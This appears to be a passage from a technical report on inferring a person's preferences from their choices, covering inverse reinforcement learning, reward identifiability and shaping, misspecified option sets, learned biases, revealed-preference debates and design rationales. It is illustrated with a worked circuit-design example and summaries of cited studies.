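Language models now attempt the same job with more information about the alternatives. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the calendars of ten invented users, such as a chief executive or a doctoral student. In each round of the main test, the model had to pick which of five clashing events the user would attend. It then received the right answer, and could look back at the previous 20 rounds. Each answer shows that the user preferred one event to four others, so the model had up to 80 comparisons to learn from.

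GPT-5 chose the wrong event 35% of the time over 104 rounds. Guessing would have been wrong 80% of the time, so the model clearly had some information about which meetings matter to people in general. But it learned little about the particular user, since its error rate was only about 9% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first. Several other models didn't improve at all. These models are no longer the best available, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

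Li and colleagues did much better by giving a model a separate memory for the user's priorities, such as which attendees or topics came first, and training it to update and apply them. Its average error was 55% lower than that of the best model without this training, and its error rate fell by 76% between the first and last quarters. The memory is in plain language, so an observer can read the priorities the model has inferred. However, the same generator produced the calendars for training and testing, and it gave every user a fixed set of priorities, while real users' priorities may be less orderly.

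## What the choices leave open, and which further cases settle it

The designer's choice of circuit A over B and C implies that w, the weight on area, is between 0.25 and about 0.43. But that calculation assumes the designer was weighing area against power, and other reward functions fit the same choice.

One reward function that fits the choice of A gives 1 point to any circuit that works and nothing to any other. All three circuits work, so A earns the maximum, as B or C would have. A reward of zero for every circuit also fits, and would fit even if the designer had drawn a broken one. An observer who looks for any reward function that makes the expert's choice optimal may therefore learn only that the circuit works, which LEAP's proof had already established. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

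Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why observation can never rule out the zero reward if experts always choose optimally. Any behaviour is optimal for an expert who doesn't care what happens, including the behaviour of an expert who does. They regard this as unavoidable but fairly harmless, like the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states, for example, lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh are more concerned with cases where two substantively different rewards both explain the behaviour so far, because further observation can distinguish between them.

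Repeated choices do count against indifference if an indifferent expert would choose at random. Suppose the designer works on five modules, each with three correct circuits, and picks the smallest circuit every time. Someone choosing at random would do this with probability (1/3)^5, or 1 in 243. Someone who strongly preferred small circuits would do it almost every time, so the five choices are up to 243 times as likely under that preference as under indifference.

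The figure holds only if the observer had size in mind beforehand. If the observer instead checks ten unrelated criteria afterwards, the chance that at least one fits five random choices is about 4%. And an indifferent designer might always take the first circuit on the list instead of choosing at random.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

In a sequence of decisions, some ambiguity remains no matter how long the observer watches. Suppose a conveyor can carry a metal part to a drill press or a milling machine. Every hour, a machinist presses one of two buttons to choose which machine the part spends the next hour on. The machinist presses the milling button 71% of the time, whichever machine the part is on now.

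Perhaps the machinist wants the part on the milling machine and gets 1 point for every hour it spends there. Or perhaps the machinist just likes pressing the milling button and gets 0.9 points for each press, wherever the part goes. Assume the discount factor, γ, is 0.9, so the machinist values a point in the next hour at 0.9 of a point now. Pressing the milling button then brings a point next hour under the first explanation, worth 0.9 now, and 0.9 points immediately under the second. In both cases, the noisy-choice model gives odds of exp(0.9) to 1 in favour of the milling button, or a probability of 71%.

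The two rewards differ by what researchers call potential-based shaping. A potential, Φ, assigns a number to each state, which in this example is the machine the part is on. Shaping changes the reward for taking action a in state s as follows:

new reward(s, a) = old reward(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (average Φ of the next state)

If the expert passes through states 0, 1, 2 and so on, these additions sum to Φ(0) − γΦ(1) + γΦ(1) − γ²Φ(2) + …, and every term after the first cancels. The total changes by Φ(0), which depends on where the expert starts but not on what the expert does.

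For the machinist, a potential of −1 for the milling machine and 0 for the drill press turns the first reward into the second.

| Part is on | Button pressed | Reward for where the part is | Shaping | Reward for the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Mill | 1 | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mill | Drill | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Drill | Mill | 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drill | Drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kang (2026) states the general result in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that two rewards produce the same noisy behaviour in a given environment (the states, the actions and the effects of the actions) if and only if they differ by shaping. So behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential. This assumes that the observer knows the discount factor, how noisy the expert is, and the exact probability of every action.

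Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved a version of this for economics in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch did so for inverse reinforcement learning in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Cao and colleagues also count how much remains open. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. The machinist's behaviour supplies two independent numbers for a reward that has four, so two remain free.

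A one-off choice, such as the one among the three circuits, has no next state. Shaping then adds the same amount to every option, so we can infer from noisy choices how much better A is than B, but not whether the designer enjoys the job.

An observer can narrow the set of possible rewards by making assumptions. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each state, such as replacing the engine in a well-known study of when to replace bus engines. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers rewards that may vary over time, and looks for one that changes as seldom as possible or depends on few features. If the observer assumes that the machinist's reward depends only on where the part is, that assumption rules out the liking for the button, even though nothing the machinist did is evidence against it.

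### Watching the expert under other conditions

Suppose an electrician swaps the wires so that each button sends the part to the other machine, and tells the machinist about the change. A machinist who wants the part on the milling machine will press the drill button 71% of the time, while one who likes the milling button itself will keep pressing it.

Cao and colleagues proved in general that if two experts have the same reward but act in sufficiently different environments, or have sufficiently different discount factors, their noisy behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. For example, a machinist who valued the next hour half as much as the present one would press the milling button 62% of the time if the reward came from the part's location, but still 71% of the time if it came from the pleasure of pressing the button.

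A second environment helps because the same actions lead to different next states there, so the same potential produces different shaping. A wrong reward can still fit the expert's choices in both environments only if it differs from the true reward by a shaping term in each. The environments are "sufficiently different" if only constant differences meet this condition.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a program can check. The program builds a matrix from the effects of the actions, with one column per state for each environment. With n states, two environments are enough exactly when 2n − 1 of the matrix's 2n columns are independent, giving it rank 2n − 1. The two wirings of the conveyor pass because their matrix has four columns and rank 3. Rolland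 and colleagues also tested a grid of 100 squares in which some moves ended on a random neighbouring square. They could recover the reward up to a constant by watching two simulated experts, one with 20% of moves randomised in this way and the other with 40%.

Some rewards can't be inferred no matter how many experts we observe. If part of the state changes by itself, like the weather, an expert may care about it without showing this in any action. A machinist may love sunny days, but this doesn't affect which button to press. Missing this preference doesn't affect predictions either, as long as the buttons don't control the weather. In a version of the grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the full reward. But after four experts had acted under different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and the inferred reward gave the right behaviour under new wind patterns.

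Knowing which criteria the expert weighs also helps determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. Observing the firm in two environments was not enough to determine the reward, as the theory predicts. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same two environments were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

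All these results require exact knowledge of the expert's behaviour. With a limited number of demonstrations, two environments can pass the rank test and still be nearly useless. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which an expert prefers one of two states. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and a tiny effect in the second. The opposite reward, under which the expert wants to avoid the preferred state, fits the first environment perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions strongly affect the next state, this wrong reward leads to very poor behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use the angles between two environments' sets of shaping terms to measure how much the environments differ,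 instead of only checking whether they differ.

### Choosing the next case

The three-circuit example shows how an observer can pick a useful case. Suppose the designer has another module to build, and only two circuits are available. D has area 16 and power 10, and E has area 13 and power 12. The weighted total is 10 + 6w for D and 12 + w for E, so D has the lower total if w is below 0.4, and E does if w is above 0.4. Either choice rules out part of the range from 0.25 to 0.43.

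The test must exclude A and B, because A beats D on both criteria and B has less area than E for the same power. If every w in the range is equally likely, the designer will pick D about 84% of the time, and that choice rules out only a small part of the range. A pair in which 4 more units of area save 2 units of power would split the range at one third, nearly in the middle.

If the designer's choices are noisy, the size of the differences in area and power matters too. Under the noisy-choice model, a designer with w = 0.3 picks D 62% of the time and one with w = 0.42 picks it 48% of the time, so one choice is weak evidence about w. If the differences were ten times as large, the probabilities would be 99% and 27%.

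The same approach can test explanations other than weights. The observer lists the rival explanations, looks for a case where they predict different choices, writes down the predictions, and then watches the expert. For example, the designer may have a fixed limit of 10 on power and choose the smallest circuit within it. This rule also explains the choice of A, since B uses too much power and C is larger. To test it, the observer needs another pair, such as F (area 10, power 10) and G (area 11, power 8).

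| Explanation | A, B or C | D or E | F or G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs area and power, w = 0.3 | A | D | G |
| Weighs area and power, w = 0.42 | A | E | G |
| Takes the smallest circuit with power up to 10 | A | D | F |
| Takes any circuit that works | Any | Either | Either |

The choice between D and E can't distinguish the power limit from a weight of 0.3, but the choice between F and G can, because every weight between 0.25 and 0.43 favours G. If the designer picks E and then F, none of the first three explanations is right, and the observer should look for one that isn't on the list. Writing down the predictions before the designer chooses makes that result harder to explain away. The last explanation fits every result, so only repeated choices can count against it.

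For sequences of actions, the observer chooses environments instead of pairs of circuits. Amin and Singh showed that if the observer can design any environment, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. They assumed that the expert always acts optimally and the reward depends only on the state. If the observer must choose from a fixed list, Amin and Singh recommend taking the environment that is expected to rule out the most rewards at each step, which comes close to the best possible plan.

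Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with noisy experts and limited demonstrations. Their program first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in at least one environment. It requests a demonstration there, updates the estimate and repeats. They proved that after the first phase, the error falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

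The tests used sets of 100 random mazes in which a simulated expert sought three goals of different value. A version of the program that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a program that took the mazes in rotation did after 100. The full version caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations, so the first phase was probably longer than necessary.

The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. The expert wandered these mazes at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. Watching the expert may therefore be useful even when it can't succeed.

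Sometimes the observer can't arrange another case and has to act on what is already known. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort methods into those that pick any reward that fits, those that guard against the worst case, and those that average over the possibilities. In the designer's case, picking any w that fits could lead to D or E, while the other two approaches favour D. If D is the wrong choice, it is at most 0.14 worse than E, while E could be up to 0.75 worse than D. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, but note that the result depends on how the observer spreads probability over the possible rewards. These methods help the observer decide without knowing the true reward, but they reveal nothing further about the designer.

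### When copying is enough

A program that only has to act like the expert doesn't need the expert's reasons as long as the same situations keep coming up and actions keep having the same effects. Copying the expert then avoids all the assumptions about option sets, noise and discounting. When Villin and colleagues used environments that all revealed the same information about the reward, copying did about as well as inferring the reward.

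Copying an expert's order of work can fail when the tools change. In the planning example, one part needs a hole on side 1 and a hole on side 4. If repositioning the part takes a minute and changing the drill bit takes five, a machinist who wants to save time drills side 1 first. The workshop then buys a machine that changes bits in 0.2 minutes. Drilling side 1 first now takes 2.2 minutes of preparation, and drilling side 4 first takes 1.4. A program that copied the machinist's order would still drill side 1 first, while a program that had inferred the wish to save time would switch to side 4.

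Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a government that relies on a model of their old decisions may misjudge the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting the specific reward rather than any reward that fits. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial trades. An analyst can't tell how investors would trade with the tax from records of how they trade without it, unless the analyst can infer what they hope to gain by trading.

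Villin and colleagues measured the difference in simulations. Each program received 100 demonstrations from small environments with 20 states, then acted in 1,000 environments it had not seen. The table gives the worst shortfall from the best possible result, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The training environments in the first set all differed from one another to a similar degree, while the second set included some that were alike and others that were very different.

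| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the reward, chooses environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infers the reward, takes environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infers the reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copies behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copies behaviour from many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With only one environment to learn from, the program that inferred a reward did worse than the one that copied. So most of the benefit came from seeing the expert under varied conditions, and inferring a reward was a way to use that variety. In the evenly varied set, a program that copied experts from many environments did nearly as well. In the unevenly varied set, only the program that chose its environments clearly did better than simple copying. The simulated experts followed the noisy-choice model exactly,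 which human experts are unlikely to do.

A program may also produce a reward function without learning more than a copier would. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, trains one network to distinguish the expert's actions from a program's, and trains the program to make them harder to distinguish. The network has separate parts for the reward and the potential, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that even if training succeeds completely and actions have predictable results, the two parts' combined score is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. A good copy of the expert's behaviour contains the same information. To extract the reward from that score, the observer has to assume that the reward depends only on the state, and the expert has to move between states in sufficiently varied ways.

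## Telling preference apart from ignorance, constraint and habit

The designer's choice of circuit A implies that w, the weight on area, is between 0.25 and about 0.43, but only if the designer knew about all three circuits, was free to use any of them and judged them correctly. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the observer may infer a trade-off that the designer never made. More observation won't necessarily correct the error, because a designer who has never heard of circuit B won't choose it in later designs either.

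*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides a framework that makes these assumptions explicit. To treat behaviour as a choice, an observer has to specify the option set and a grounding function, which maps each option to its outcome. The noisy-choice model then gives the probability that the person chooses each option. If the person always picks the best option, the model reduces to the inequalities in the three-circuit example.

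Suppose someone switches off a robot when the only other option was to do nothing. The robot then stands still instead of doing what it was about to do, so the observer can infer that the person preferred the first outcome to the second. Jeon and colleagues warn that the option set behind a demonstration is usually implicit, so the observer may be wrong about what the options were.

### Options the expert didn't know about

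If the designer never knew about circuit B, choosing A over C shows only that w is above 1/4. w could be 0.8, which would make B the best circuit. An observer who assumes that the designer rejected B would expect the designer to pick D over E for the next module, but a designer with w = 0.8 would pick E.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys a flashy, expensive pack of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

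They then tested which errors in the option set do the most harm. A simulated person crossed a grid containing lava by the best route in one option set. A robot interpreted that route as a choice from a different set, inferred a reward function and planned its own route. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options, averaged over 24 cases for each kind of error. "Best option" means the best one in either set.

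| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's options, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's options, plus others | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the typical error did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, including one of 24.7. Such losses can happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

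The same thing could happen with the circuits. Suppose a designer who cares only about area (w = 1) knows about only circuit C, with an area of 20, and a fourth circuit, with an area of 24. The designer picks C because it is smaller. An observer who has never heard of the fourth circuit assumes the options were A, B and C. Because C is the largest of those three, the observer wrongly concludes that w is below 1/4.

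Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, since the worst errors occurred when the robot's list left out some of the person's real options. But a long list also has risks. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and lost 0.666 as a result. The main test used random option sets, so its results are better evidence of which errors are dangerous than of how often people cause them.

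An observer can deal with this kind of ignorance by showing the designer circuit B before the choice, much as VEXED listed its rules.

### Rules and missing information

The designer may also know about B and C but avoid them for a reason the observer has left out. Suppose the company's house style discourages a type of gate that both circuits use, and the designer adds a penalty of 5 points to each. B's total is then 17 − 2w and C's is 12 + 13w, while A's is still 9 + 5w. A now has the lowest total at every w from 0 to 1, as it would with any penalty above 4. The designer's choice therefore gives no information about the trade-off between area and power, and the range from 0.25 to 0.43 is unfounded.

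Sometimes the missing criterion is a fact that the expert could see but nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If the data don't include blood pressure, a standard program may rate the second treatment as better and count the doctors' choice as a mistake a quarter of the time.

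Their own program assumes that the doctors chose well and estimates how much hidden information this would require. It fits one reward function to the recorded data, then keeps that function fixed and searches for the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the doctors' decisions look right. In simulated navigation tasks, the adjustments averaged 1.1 or 1.2 in size when the program lacked one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when it lacked two.

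Benac and colleagues also tested this on real decisions about treating low blood pressure in intensive care. When the program was given only the elapsed time, the standard method matched 55% of the decisions, and the adjustments averaged 13.7 in size. Adding a few uninformative measurements made almost no difference. With all the recorded measurements, the standard method matched 63%, and the average adjustment fell to 5.6. So some of the apparent inconsistency disappears when the program has more of the information the doctors had. But the program can't distinguish whether the remaining adjustments reflect missing facts, real mistakes or differences in the doctors' priorities, because it assumes that the doctors chose well and shared one basic reward function.

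Other programs infer rules along with preferences. Ruling out an option makes the others more probable. For example, at w = 0.3, the noisy-choice model gives A a probability of 0.48, which rises to 0.60 if a rule forbids B. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use this effect to find forbidden squares on a grid. Their program forbids the unvisited square whose exclusion most increases the probability of the observed routes, and repeats this until the improvement is too small to matter.

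The program also sorts the travellers into groups with different preferences. In the test, one simulated traveller liked grass and another liked rocks, but neither entered the water. The program correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also wrongly marked several dry squares that neither traveller had any reason to visit, so the fact that travellers never visited a square did not reliably show that a rule forbade it.

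Better evidence comes from people who would gain by breaking the rule. If a colleague who cares mostly about area also draws circuit A, even with B on the page, the observer should suspect a rule against B. The observer could then watch the designer work for a client with no house style.

Mistaking a constraint for a preference may do no harm until the constraint changes. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel decisions, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward function can represent the effects of unavailable options as preferences. For example, a program could reproduce the routes of lorries too tall for a low bridge by giving their drivers a dislike of the bridge. It would then predict that the drivers would keep avoiding the bridge after it was raised. Tran and colleagues recommend specifying the possible actions separately from the reward.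 Even then, a driver may not have considered every possible route.

### What the expert believed

An expert who knows all the options can still be wrong about what they lead to. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review work in economics and computer science on inferring both preferences and beliefs, and explain that choices alone can't determine both.

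In the two-button example, a machinist who gets 1 point for each hour the part spends on the milling machine, and who trusts the buttons, presses the milling button 71% of the time. A machinist who gets 2 points an hour, but believes that the milling button works only half the time and otherwise sends the part to the drill press, would press it just as often. The observer can infer the product of the points per hour and the believed probability that the button works, but not either number separately.

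Economists often assume that people's beliefs are correct, so they only have to infer the preferences. An observer who knows the preferences can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game. With some assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, an observer can use their choice of where to serve to infer how they think each direction affects their chances of winning.

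The observer could ask the circuit designer to estimate each circuit's power before choosing. Suppose the designer has misread the data sheet and thinks B uses 14 units of power instead of 12. The designer then calculates B's cost as 14 − 4w, so choosing A implies only that w is between 0.25 and about 0.56.

### Errors and habits

People also make mistakes when they know the options and the facts, and they do some things out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate these from preferences. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all of a person's skills, biases and habits. Here are four explanations of a designer who always draws A:

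| What the designer wants | How the designer chooses |
|---|---|
| A low total of area and power, with w = 0.3 | Picks the circuit that best achieves this |
| A high total of area and power, with w = 0.3 | Picks the circuit that worst achieves this |
| Nothing in particular | Draws A out of habit |
| To draw A | Picks the circuit that best achieves this |

Every reward function fits the expert's behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour. Watching the expert in other environments resolved some of the earlier ambiguities, but it doesn't resolve this one. When the electrician swaps the wires, a machinist who wants the part on the milling machine switches buttons, and so does a machinist who wants it on the drill press but always does the opposite of what would get it there.

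The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue as follows:

1. A program that contains the person's true reward and planner can generate the person's behaviour, so a program for the behaviour alone needs to be at most slightly longer.
2. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into the explanation "wants nothing and does this anyway" or "wants to do exactly this".
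3. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits.
4. The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. One experiment found, for instance, that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods.

Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds only a few characters to the description, so the designer who wants a high total and always fails is about as simple to describe as the one who wants a low total and succeeds.

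The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove it. An explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest one that generates the behaviour. If people's actions come from wants and biases, a program that describes those wants and biases may be the shortest, and the empty explanations built from it would be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much, since someone could "explain" all of physics with a single law that lists every event, yet few people would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

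This objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, though. To do that, an observer has to assume that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and think people must share such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want. Assuming this kind of competence seems safe for experts at work, but it isn't precise enough to show which of their actions are mistakes.

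*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn the planner and the reward together. The data came from simulated travellers on grids with a few good and bad squares. Some travellers planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half of them also acted with random noise. The table shows the share of the possible reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function, averaged over 12 kinds of traveller.

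| How the program treated the travellers' planning | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that it was perfect | 67% |
| Assumed the noisy-choice model | 80% |
| Learned it, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it with no starting assumption | 3% |

The last version predicted travellers' moves best. For travellers who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. Yet the reward it inferred was almost useless, much as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. So good predictions are not evidence that an observer has found what the expert wants.

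Learning the travellers' biases brought gains, but the program used a neural network to imitate planning, and this lost about 10 points compared with exact calculation when the travellers were perfect planners. These were simple simulations, and better networks might reduce the loss.

An observer could use tasks with known rewards to test the circuit designer for habit. Suppose the designer enters a contest in which the smallest working circuit wins, and draws circuit A even though the smaller circuit B is on the page. The designer can't be doing this to save power, so the cause is probably habit or error, and the observer can allow for it when interpreting the designer's ordinary work. This assumes that the designer makes the same mistakes in both settings, which Shah, Gundotra and colleagues consider a strong assumption.

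Mistakes can reveal preferences if the observer knows what kind to expect. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational traveller avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the observer can't tell which one the traveller prefers. An over-optimistic traveller takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the choice reveals the preference.

Many methods rely on a fixed model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most of them assume people are indifferent to risk, which is often false. Under that assumption, a designer who picks a circuit because its delay is predictable might seem not to care about speed.

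### Learning from imperfect experts

Some recent methods allow for imperfect experts. Villin and colleagues extend their analysis to an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or who is more or less consistent than the observer assumes. In their model, misjudging the expert's consistency only changes the scale of the inferred reward, so an expert who is twice as consistent as expected seems to care twice as much about everything. This would not affect the relative weights the expert seems to give area and power.

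Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, not a model of how people make mistakes. Their program finds all the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

For the three circuits, suppose the designer's choice is never more than 1 point worse than the best. Choosing A then implies that w is between 0.125 and about 0.57, a wider range than before. A second designer with the same priorities, whose choices are always within half a point of the best, picks E over D. This requires w to be at least 0.3, so the two choices together narrow the range to between 0.3 and about 0.57.

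Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can never widen the range. If the demonstrators vary enough, the program can come close to the rewards under which an ideal expert's behaviour is best, even if no demonstrator is nearly ideal. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep making a sizeable error, while their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small.

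All this depends on the limits being correct. If the designer's true w is 0.8, A is 2.6 points worse than B, so a limit of 1 point excludes the true value. Knowing how far an expert falls short is hard without already knowing what the expert is trying to achieve, so the limits have to come from other evidence, such as tasks with known rewards.

### Showing and doing

Even an expert who makes no mistakes may choose differently when someone is watching. In *Showing versus doing* (2016), Mark Ho and colleagues had people move around a grid on which some colours of square could lose them points. People trying to show an observer which colours were safe took different, more informative routes than people just trying to score well. Even standard inverse reinforcement learning programs, which weren't designed to account for teaching, learned more from the demonstrators' routes.

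An action chosen to teach can also mislead. Suppose the designer has w = 0.3 and is teaching an apprentice who thinks w is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. Under the noisy-choice model, seeing the designer draw A raises the apprentice's confidence in 0.3 only to 57%. Seeing C raises it to 87%, because a designer with w = 0.5 would hardly ever choose such a large circuit. C is only 0.4 worse than A for the designer, who may well draw it to show the apprentice that w is 0.3.

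This works for the apprentice, but another observer who later finds the drawing and applies the inequalities would wrongly conclude that w is below 1/4.

The opposite mistake is to assume that someone doing ordinary work is trying to teach. In *Literal or pedagogic human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan considered a robot that doesn't know whether a person is teaching. They proved that, when the two share a goal, it is safer for the robot to assume that the person is simply doing the task. LEAP largely avoids the problem because its users are doing their own work.

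### Is a preference more than a pattern of choices?

So far, this report has treated a preference as something behind the expert's choices that the observer tries to discover. The economist Paul Samuelson wanted a theory of consumer demand that didn't depend on anything behind the choices. In his work on "revealed preference", from 1938 onwards, choosing A when B is available reveals a preference for A over B. The theory requires consistent choices, so a person who has chosen A in this way should not choose B on another occasion when A is available.

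Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), argued that an observer can't judge whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. In his example, a polite guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding a second apple seems to reverse the guest's preference between an apple and nothing. A supporter of Samuelson's approach can reply that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. But the observer has to know that politeness matters to the guest before describing the options that way.

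The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead, so his suicide doesn't show that he prefers death to life with her. For Hausman, a preference is a person's overall comparison of the alternatives. It helps explain choices but can't be defined by them. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related criticism of revealed preference: a person who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

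The two sides disagree about whether there is a "real reason" to find. If a preference is only a pattern of choices, two designers whose circuits would match in every possible situation have the same preference, even if one is saving transistors and the other is following a habit. The value of w then summarizes what a designer would do, and an observer who can predict every choice knows the designer's preferences completely. Sen and Hausman hold that the two designers may differ in a way that matters, and that choices are only part of the evidence.

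The difference is clearest when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose a designer who wants to save power misreads the data sheet and picks the circuit that uses more. On Hausman's view, the designer preferred low power all along, and an observer who learns about the misreading should correct the estimate of w. An observer who defines preference by choice has to record a preference for the circuit that uses more power, then a change of preference when the designer rereads the sheet.

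## Asking for the reason, or having a model write it

An observer can also ask the designer why they chose a circuit. The designer may name a criterion that the observer left out and could not have identified from any number of further choices.

Suppose circuits H and J both have an area of 12 and use 10 units of power, but H takes 3 minutes to test after manufacture and J takes 8. An observer who records only area and power gives both circuits the same total, whatever w is:

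12w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 2w

The noisy-choice model therefore predicts that the designer will pick each circuit half the time. If the designer picks H ten times in a row, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries, the observer can tell that the model leaves something out, but not what. The reason could be that H is quicker to test, easier to read or first on the list.

If the designer says "H is quicker to test", the observer can time the tests and add test time as a third criterion. The observer still doesn't know how much the designer would give up for a quicker test, and needs more of the designer's choices to find out. A designer who would accept 4 more units of area to save 5 minutes, but not 8 more, values a minute at between 0.8 and 1.6 units of area.

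The answer is evidence of the designer's motivating reason, but it could also be wrong.

### Writing the reasons down at the time

Designers of software and user interfaces sometimes keep a design rationale, a record of the options they considered and the reasons for their choice. One notation for this is QOC, which stands for Questions, Options and Criteria. For the question "Which circuit should we use for this module?", the designer's record might look like this:

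| Option | Small area | Low power | Quick to test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good | Chosen |
| B | Good | Poor | Poor | Rejected |
| C | Poor | Good | Good | Rejected |

A design rationale gives an observer the options and the criteria, which the earlier methods had to assume. The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* points out that if somebody later finds an apparently better solution, the rationale shows whether the designers had considered and rejected it or had never thought of it. An observer would then not mistake a designer who had never heard of circuit B for one who disliked it. The rationale doesn't include trade-off weights, though, so the observer can learn that circuit C was too large, but not how much power it would have had to save to make up for its size.

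The main drawback is that the designer has to spend time writing the QOC record in addition to designing the circuit, whereas LEAP learned from steps its users were taking anyway. The extra work also mostly benefits whoever has to change the circuit later.

Some methods, such as IBIS (Issue-Based Information System), record people's arguments while they are deciding. Designers can also reconstruct the options and criteria afterwards, which interrupts them less but makes it easier to produce a record tidier than the decision was. A designer filling in the table a week later might add circuit B for completeness, and an observer would then wrongly conclude that the designer had rejected it.

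### Learning from choices and reasons together

A stated reason can also make each choice more informative. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, which was better on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. Their program treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, so it can swap the two mushrooms' values for that feature and leave the person's preference unchanged.

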